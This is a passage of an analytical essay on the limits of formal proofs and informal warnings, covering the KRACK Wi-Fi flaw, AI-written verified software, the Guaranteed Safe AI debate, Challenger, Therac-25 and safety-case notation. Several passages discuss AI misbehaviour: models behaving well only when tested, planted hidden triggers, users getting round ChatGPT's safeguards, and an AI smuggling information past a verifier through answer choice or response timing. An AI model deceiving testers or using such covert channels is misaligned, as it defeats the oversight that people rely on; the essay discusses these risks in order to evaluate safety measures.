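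It can run twice, because a router sends the third message again if it gets no reply, and an attacker can block the reply. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that installing the key again resets a counter that the phone uses to scramble each packet differently. Two packets then get the same scrambling, and an attacker who knows the contents of one can work out the other. The flaw was worse in some versions of Android and Linux, which installed a key of all zeros. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack, and the public register of vulnerabilities has ten entries for it.

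The attack does not contradict the 2005 proof, as Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out, because the attacker never learns the key that the phone and the router agreed on. Changhua He and colleagues had not modelled when a device should install the key, or how often. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues built a more detailed model that included the counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

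Vanhoef started with the weakest kind of informal evidence, an idle question about one line of code. Anyone who dismissed it by citing the proof would have been wrong about Wi-Fi's security, even though the proof was correct. But Vanhoef had a big advantage over the tester who senses that the model is evasive, because he could say exactly what he suspected and so could turn it into an attack that nobody could dispute.

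### A verified program meets 105 million inputs

AI agents now write both programs and proofs, and someone has already repeated the older experiments on their work. In 2026 ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems is that if lean-zip compresses and then decompresses any data smaller than a gigabyte, the original comes back exactly.

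*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer left a Claude agent to look for faults in the code. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. The agent relied mainly on *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of nearly 106 million runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on old attacks against zlib.

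It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two faults nearby. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That part uses the file size declared in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then allocates only 23 bytes, and the program can try to read far more than that into them. Like the midpoint fault, this is an integer overflow, but it is in the code that verified programs run on. It was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that date.

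The round-trip theorem also leaves a gap, because it covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker sends files made some other way. It would hold even for a "compressor" that left all data unchanged. The agents proved other properties too, and Lean's type system provides much of lean-zip's memory safety, so lean-zip has much stronger assurance than the theorem alone provides. But someone who read only "verified as correct" could not tell which inputs the claim covered.

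### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest effort so far began with fuzzing. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually fuzzes open-source software with small test programs that each feed an input to one part of a library. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned such tests into theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

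EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 test programs, that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The small core of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Another account puts the total at a billion. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a memory fault in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

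Anthropic and Theorem modelled each test as a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, under a model of how Linux behaves. According to OpenNET, the guarantee doesn't cover faults that come from running several threads at once, linking to other libraries while the program runs, or malfunctioning hardware. An application may also call a library in ways that no test program does. Most people who use these libraries don't run the proved code itself, because their computers need a version compiled for a different processor.

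*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for the x86 processors found in most PCs. Like the RISC-V proofs, it concerns the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and a fault like those in CompCert's front end could not go undetected.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Infusion pump software that reads "1,5" as 15 exits normally and delivers ten times the intended dose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for. A no-crash theorem has the same limitation as the fuzz tests it came from. Claude found some logic errors while writing the proofs, but the theorems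 do not rule out others.

For a few programs, Claude proved much more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a written account of how Python behaves. The proof could not check whether that account was right, so the team behind the proof ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. Yang and colleagues used the same method to test compilers.

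### The work that is left

When proofs become easy to produce, the hard part is getting the specification right. Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models because the proof checker will reject any nonsense they produce. That is a good argument about proofs, but specifications have no such checker. If an agent writes both the specification and the proof, and the specification is too weak, the checker will accept a valid proof of something nobody needed.

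People who work in verification have been quick to point out that faults can lie outside the proof. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that a model given a few short prompts had formalised some of the company's code and produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but think such a run doesn't yet settle whether the code is correct. They argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells help with these tasks, which gives them an interest in that conclusion, but the bug-finding studies support it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by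 it.

Some requirements are hard to state in a formal language. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes this point about TLA+, a language for describing designs in which many things happen at once. TLA+ represents a system as a set of possible behaviours, each a sequence of states. An engineer can require that at most one traffic light is ever green, or that a light eventually turns yellow, because each of these requirements applies to one behaviour at a time. The requirement that a model act the same whether or not someone is testing it compares two behaviours, so it cannot be written directly in this form. It is one of the requirements that the team with the uneasy tester would most like to check.

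*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal, a messaging app. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The 2005 Wi-Fi proof missed the flaw in how devices carried out the protocol because it covered only a description of the protocol. Proofs about the code itself close much of the gap between the description and what devices run.

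The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of proof for every line that needs human judgement, which saves people a lot of review. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to read, and a mistake in any of them could lead to another fault like the one in key installation.

### A guarantee for AI systems

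Software has the convenience that its surroundings are mostly other things engineers have written down. Some AI researchers want guarantees for AI systems that act in the wider world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
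- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI system that manages a power grid, the world model might describe how much each line heats up under load, and the specification might forbid any line from exceeding a certain temperature. The verifier would check each proposed action before it took effect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof of perfect safety from the verifier, but also a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm or, in harder cases, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

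They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in systems this dangerous. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A saboteur could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A model might recognise a test and behave well only then, and the conditions in which people use a system drift away from those in which it was tested. They compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell down within a decade and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent.

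Their example of a test-based guarantee is weaker than it looks. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing this test. To be 95 per cent confident in the claim, the testers would need about three million miles without an intervention. This helps their case, because showing a low failure rate through testing takes even more driving than they suggest.

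### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that any formal guarantee concerns a simplified model of the world. His example was the Perseverance lander, whose engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed. Nobody proved anything about landing on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but he thought the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling and specification.

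Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, made a related argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks its advocates over-claim. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A verifier with a world model avoids that difficulty, but in his view someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, where they list what might go wrong and ask why it would or wouldn't. This resembles the search for defeaters in a safety case.

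Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, published a long reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann largely agrees that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model, but says that the programme doesn't try to, and that the AI system can be completely opaque as long as its outputs have to pass the verifier.

She answers that world models can be vague as long as they aren't wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may still be enough to prove that nothing melts. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. It errs towards caution, so it will forbid some harmless actions.

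One of her examples shows how an approximation can simplify verification and be sound for the specified hazard, yet offer no protection against others. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, she suggests, scientists need only check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and ban the virus if so. They needn't simulate a whole body. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which may be acceptable. But a virus that destroyed the world's rice crop would pass, because the specification covers only human infection.

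Ammann's defence against hidden messages has the same problem. An AI system might smuggle out information through its choice among several correct answers. She proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the system can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining. A commenter on her post pointed out that the system could also convey information by how long it takes to answer. As with Wi-Fi, the proof would still be valid because it doesn't cover this leak.

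In addition to the proof, Ammann wants a monitor that compares the running system with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system when they diverge. In one design, the verifier has to show only that the backup could still rescue the situation over the next couple of steps, rather than that the advanced system is safe for years ahead. This is the most practical part of the proposal, because there is much less to prove.

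Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and commented on the post that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. His other complaint is harder to answer. He wrote that advocates limit the approach to closed and well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that current AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for its importance. Ammann's own list partly supports him. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, but she excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, and chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. Much of what worries people about current AI models falls under those exclusions.

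He also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because less than a year had passed since the original paper.

By late 2026, the proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries had settled part of the argument. They bore out Ammann's prediction that AI would soon make verification cheap, for which she had cited models that went from solving 26 per cent of a set of formal mathematics problems to 63 per cent in a year. She had also named secure software as one of the main benefits. Hatfield-Dodds had replied that better software security would be great but wasn't really an AI safety agenda. Other commenters disagreed, partly because attackers can steal models from a developer with insecure computers.

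Dickson's objection still stands. The 2026 projects took their world models from processor designs and operating systems, and their specifications from existing tests, published standards and a documented protocol. Both sides already thought these closed domains were feasible, so the projects provide little evidence about whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a power grid, let alone a laboratory or a hospital.

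### Where informal evidence could enter

Some of this programme's language makes it sound like a plan to exclude everything short of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast their approach with those that rely mainly on testing, or on "informal arguments based on qualitative or pre-theoretic intuitions". Steve Omohundro, another co-author, commented under Ammann's post that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that opponents of such proofs had preferred "sloppy" design.

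But these are claims that informal evidence isn't enough, not that it is worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety case may use "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments", and they want society to decide by collective deliberation which risks to accept. Ammann wants to combine guarantees with current methods.

Omohundro's own example depends on expert judgement. Hatfield-Dodds had mocked the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed that. In his example, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine cannot make anything else. The board can use any evidence it likes, including hunches. The proof then enforces the board's decision against an AI system that might try to get round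 it.

So the people who write the specification can take informal evidence into account before the proof. It is less clear what happens to evidence that turns up afterwards. Suppose the grid has a valid certificate and an operator reports that the AI system has started behaving oddly at dawn, though she can't say how. The monitor shows nothing unusual because it compares only the quantities in the world model with their predicted values, and those are all normal. Ammann wants models that people can read and revise together, so an engineer could investigate and perhaps add a variable, but nothing in the certificate obliges anyone to do so.

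If a valid certificate settles the decision to keep running, the operator's report can't change that decision, so by Good's reasoning it has no value, however accurate she is. Ammann's design already lets one kind of evidence override the certificate, since it switches control to the backup when a reading departs from the model. The grid's owners could give an operator's report the same power for an hour or two while someone investigates. This would cause some false alarms, but a cautious backup system would make them less harmful.

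## Accident investigations: Challenger and Therac-25

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol argued that the space shuttle Challenger should not launch in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. When someone on the conference call asked them to quantify the danger, they had no figure. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which Thiokol had built. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) quotes the participants at length, so readers can follow the engineers' warning almost hour by hour.

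### A joint that did not work as designed

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each "field joint" between cases. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap, with the second as a backup. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design alone. He repeated the objection in memos he drafted in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply to them.

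In November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring in flight for the first time. The designers had expected no erosion. Managers at Thiokol and NASA kept the shuttle flying without redesigning the joint, and worked out how much erosion they could accept. They calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. The calculation didn't cover this case because it applied only to rings that had sealed, and this ring never did.

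Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, responded with a "launch constraint", which required a review of the problem before every flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Thiokol's engineers were more alarmed. Roger Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that if a field joint failed in the same way, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup ring held. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the joint. Brian Russell told the Commission that he had drafted the request "because I was asked to do it".

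### The conference call

The coldest launch before the Challenger accident was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. The forecast for Challenger's last launch was in the twenties Fahrenheit, and the joint was later estimated to have been at 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

The engineers' physical argument was that cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to move into the gap, while the joint opens within a fraction of a second of ignition. If the first ring sealed late, the second might no longer be able to seal at all. Thiokol had tested how well a ring sprang back as a gap opened. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

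None of this gave a probability of failure. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern and said only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone reasonably objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the recovered hardware himself, and that the cold flight had left far more soot, which was also much blacker.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the engineers' data did not change the case for flying. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until it was clear nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering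 hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend a launch.

That night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, because he considered it settled at his own level. Aldrich and three other senior officials told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

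### The flights left off the chart

During the call, the participants discussed how damage to the field joints varied with temperature. They looked only at the seven flights that had suffered damage, which had taken place at 53 to 75°F and showed no clear trend. They left out the undamaged flights, all of which had been warm, because they thought those flights contained no information about the effect of temperature. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints the chart of the seven flights and a fuller one from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley.

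The Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of the twenty lost its boosters at sea, so the second figure should be three of nineteen. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 1 in 253, which anyone on the call could have worked out with a pocket calculator.

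The result depends partly on what one counts. Engineers had also raised the air pressure they used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure made holes in the protective putty that let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. The Commission's flight-by-flight record contains enough detail to check whether this matters:

| Flights and joints counted | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above | Chance that all the cold flights are damaged if temperature has no effect |
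|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all 23 flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 253 |
| Field joints, only the 15 flights after the pressure change | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 91 |
| Field and nozzle joints, all 23 flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | About 1 in 9 |

The pattern remains after accounting for the leak check, but it is much weaker when the nozzle joints are included, because they were often damaged in warm weather too. There was good reason to look at the field joints separately, since Thiokol had written in August 1985 that they posed the greatest potential risk. But an analyst that evening would have had to make that choice without knowing which joint would fail.

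Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a statistical model to the 23 flights and estimated the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) stresses that this is an enormous extrapolation, from flights between 53 and 81°F down to 31°F. The 13 per cent figure is therefore rough, but even a rough figure would have answered the question that Boisjoly could not, and it would have supported him. NASA and Thiokol had the data for a proper formal analysis in their own records, but neither had done one.

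Edward Tufte, who writes about graphics, later blamed the engineers for presenting their evidence badly. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) rejected that charge. Whoever was at fault, the managers who asked for numbers could also have asked for data from the missing flights.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

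The best available record supported the engineers. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities, and described this as a difference in philosophy. Managers elsewhere in NASA rejected engineers' judgement because it came without numbers, but both groups chose a standard of evidence that favoured flying.

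The shuttle's record of 24 successful flights was weak evidence for the managers' estimate that one flight in 100,000 would end in disaster. If that estimate were right, 24 successes in a row would be almost certain, but there would still be a 79 per cent chance of them if one flight in 100 ended in disaster. The likelihood ratio in favour of the managers' estimate is therefore only about 1.3.

Feynman also criticised a number that NASA did use. Erosion had reached a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this "a safety factor of three", treating a sign of failure as evidence of safety. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect any crack. The formula for predicting erosion was no more reassuring, since some of the measurements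 it was based on were twice as high as the fitted curve. Boisjoly's warning lacked the precision of the managers' safety factor and had no figure attached, but it described how the joint could fail.

### What the rules excluded and what pressure excluded

NASA's rules were enough to keep some evidence from being logged or reported. The tracking system carried anomalies forward from one flight to the next, but the booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it. On the morning of the launch, a crew checking for ice took infrared readings of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the lower end of the right one, where the joint later failed. The crew did not report the readings because no launch rule mentioned surface temperature.

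The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed much of the decision to NASA's normal working practices. Her 1996 book, discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a culture that discounted concerns engineers could not quantify. Her account fits the conference call well and does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith.

Thiokol was also under pressure from its customer, NASA, and from the schedule. Several people said that Mulloy had asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, and he agreed that he might have used some of those words. Mason said that NASA's comments made little difference to him, but the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

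To separate the two influences, we can ask what would have happened if NASA had demanded the same quality of evidence from both sides. Nobody could have proved that the joint was safe at 31°F, just as Boisjoly could not prove that it was dangerous. In support of launching, Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but these used a test device instead of a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that included the putty was at 40°F.

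NASA normally required contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Under that rule, the lack of data would have kept Challenger on the ground. Lund testified that on this occasion the requirement was reversed, and he and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor would not work, which they could not have done. As Feynman remarked at the hearing, a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

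The demand for numbers was harmful on the night before the launch because launching had become the default. Pressure from NASA probably helped to change the default, though witnesses disagreed about how much. Missing evidence explains less of what happened in the preceding months. Senior officials did not hear about the launch constraint or the worry about cold in the reviews before each flight. But in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of erosion, and advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. The Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but headquarters let the shuttle keep flying.

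### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* reports that eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread out, or with X-rays, which required a far stronger beam. Patients' safety therefore depended on the beam's strength matching the rest of the set-up, and the machine relied almost entirely on software to ensure this.

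*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account of the case. The manufacturer had assessed the machine with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the events that could cause it. Analysts give each basic event a probability and combine these to find the probability of the accident. The manufacturer's tree left out software errors and gave very small probabilities to computer faults. Those probabilities could therefore cover only the computer breaking down, not a working computer running a faulty program.

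A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the faults on a tree add up to one overdose per billion treatments. Suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that the program contains an error that causes an overdose once in 10,000 treatments. The overall probability of an overdose per treatment is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure from the tree. More careful estimates of the hardware faults would not narrow that gap.

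The evidence that the Therac-25 was malfunctioning came from patients' injuries, not measured faults. The manufacturer modified machines in September 1985 after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. That December, a woman treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her right hip. The hospital continued treating her. Leveson and Turner write that, as with an earlier overdose at a hospital called Kennestone, nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until people understood the later accidents.

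*The Therac-25 Incidents*, a teaching summary of the case, attributes part of the delay to investigators who assumed that hardware was to blame and examined only the hardware. The fault tree was built on the same assumption. Once people had ruled out software as a cause, finding no broken part looked like evidence that the machine was sound, and the explanation for a patient's burn seemed to lie with the patient.

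The real cause was also hard to reproduce. Feitelson traces the overdoses to race conditions in how the program read what operators typed. A race condition is an error whose effect depends on which of two steps finishes first, so the program can work correctly for months and then fail when someone types at an unusual speed. If an engineer's test session has a 5 per cent chance of triggering the error, a session without a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and should barely reduce anyone's suspicion. The operator who was at the keyboard when a patient was hurt may be a better source of evidence than the test.

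It is harder to say how much commercial pressure contributed to the Therac-25 accidents than to the Challenger accident. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25, so only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed and managed the software. Leveson and Turner add that fear of liability and lost business makes the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to discover. The first safety analysis left out software before any patient had been overdosed, so a wish to dismiss complaints cannot explain the omission. But it could well explain why the manufacturer did not revisit the analysis once complaints arrived.

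The Therac-25 accidents are famous but not typical. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as conditions that nobody considered, whereas these involved errors in the code. A proof that the Therac-25's program met a good specification might have prevented its overdoses, but it would not prevent accidents caused by mistaken requirements. Thirty years later, Leveson finds in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still have the great confidence in software that lay behind the faulty analysis, and that software often controls even the hardware backups.

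### The limits of accident cases

People study Challenger and the Therac-25 because they ended badly, which makes them a poor guide to how often informal warnings are right. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 launches fail, and that engineers object before 9 of those 10 and before 99 of the 990 that succeed. Someone who reads only the accident files will find an unheeded warning in nine cases out of ten, even though 99 of the 108 objections were false alarms.

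It may still be right to act on such objections. In this example, an objection raises the probability of disaster from 1 to about 8 per cent, and a few days' delay is minor compared with the loss of seven lives. But this calculation depends on how often such objections are false alarms, which accident reports rarely record, including those from later inquiries such as the one into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Experiments that score people's judgements against known outcomes record both false alarms and missed dangers.

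On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice from the launch tower might hit the vehicle's heat-resistant tiles. Its managers had no data on such conditions and said they could not assure NASA it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch despite Rockwell's warning, which did not come true.

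The Commission found that the ice played no part in the accident. It still called the decision to launch questionable, and noted that NASA again seemed to want proof of danger instead of proof of safety. Rockwell's vice president of engineering had thought damage unlikely but possible, so the company's warning was not foolish. It took much the same form as Thiokol's, describing an unfamiliar condition and a way it might do harm, but giving no probability. Someone who didn't know the outcome would find it hard to tell from the form of the two warnings which one mattered more. We know about Rockwell's in such detail only because the launch failed for a different reason.

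Hindsight also makes the O-ring warnings look clearer than they were. Five shuttles flew safely between Boisjoly's July 1985 memo and the Challenger launch, and each flight would have looked to a manager like slight evidence that Boisjoly worried too much. The investigators already knew that the joint had failed when they selected documents scattered among several organisations and collected them in one volume. The managers had received those warnings among many others about parts that never caused an accident.

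A fairer test would use records that people made before they knew the outcome, and would include successes. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* partly does this. It examines both failures and successes in monitoring systems, and treats choosing a warning threshold as an optimisation problem. A low threshold causes needless delays and teaches people to ignore alarms, while a high one misses real faults, so nobody can set it sensibly from accidents alone.

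## Safety cases, their notation and the Nimrod review

Morton Thiokol's managers recommended a launch after their engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. A safety case should rule out that kind of reasoning, because the burden of proof is on the developer and missing evidence counts against release. But a written argument can have gaps that readers overlook, and its format affects which gaps are visible.

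### A small safety case in two notations

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that links goals to strategies and evidence. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of its use in industry, explains that the York researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument directly, but engineers needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail. According to figures from 2014 that Feakins and colleagues cite, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

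Suppose the company with the uneasy tester draws one for its model:

| Element | Shape | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | The model is acceptably safe to release | Main claim |
| Strategy 1 | Parallelogram | Argue that each hazard on the list is under control | Explains how Goals 2 and 3 support Goal 1 |
| Context 1 | Box with rounded ends | The hazard list | Context for Strategy 1 |
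| Assumption 1 | Oval marked "A" | The list contains every credible hazard | Assumption behind Strategy 1 |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The model does not reveal private data | Supports Goal 1 |
| Solution 1 | Circle | Results of 5,000 attempts to extract data | Supports Goal 2 |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle | The model does not give dangerous instructions | Supports Goal 1 |
| Solution 2 | Circle | Report by testers who tried to obtain such instructions | Supports Goal 3 |

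The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets the rules for these diagrams. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads show context. Whoever draws this diagram asserts that Goals 2 and 3, if true, are enough to establish Goal 1. The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so the author does not have to support Assumption 1. It also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true.

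In the notation called claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), the same case's three goals become claims and its two solutions become evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are examining. The safety case's author therefore needs an argument between the test results and the claim about private data, such as "5,000 attempts by skilled attackers would expose any leak that users are likely to cause". In GSN, a strategy can only link goals to other goals, so the arrow runs straight from Goal 2 to the test results, and the author can leave out the reason for thinking the tests are enough.

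The two notations also treat the assumption differently. The consultancy Adelard groups facts, assumptions and lower-level claims together as the evidence for an argument. The assumption "The list contains every credible hazard" would appear beside the claims about private data and dangerous instructions, so a reader might be more likely to ask what supports it.

### Where an unexplained observation fits

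The tester can say only that the model's answers feel evasive. She cannot enter her notes as a solution in core GSN, because a solution can only support a goal. She could attach them as context, but context is for interpreting a claim, and her notes bear on whether to believe it. If she could name a hazard, such as "the model conceals what it can do", the team could add a goal for it and mark it with a hollow diamond, which would show readers that nobody has developed the argument yet. But she has only a reason to doubt Assumption 1, and core GSN has no symbol for recording doubt.

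Core GSN also has no way to show evidence against a claim, whether formal or informal. If 40 of the 5,000 attempts had extracted private data, the author could not show that result in the diagram as a reason against Goal 2, and would have to improve the model, weaken the goal or leave the result out.

The 2021 standard added a way to draw objections. A dashed arrow shows that a goal or solution *challenges* another element or link, and a cross marks an element as *defeated*. The tester's notes could become a solution that challenges Assumption 1. If she wrote her objection as a goal instead, it would be incomplete until it was supported by an argument and evidence, which she cannot yet provide. The standard warns that people easily challenge sound evidence when they actually object to how it has been used. The tester does not dispute the test results, so she should challenge the assumption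 or the strategy.

SCSC leaves open whether a challenge defeats its target immediately. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target stays defeated until someone defeats the challenge. Under that rule, the company would have to answer the tester before it could claim that its hazard list was complete. But the standard also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt for people to resolve later, and a company that used that process might release the model in the meantime.

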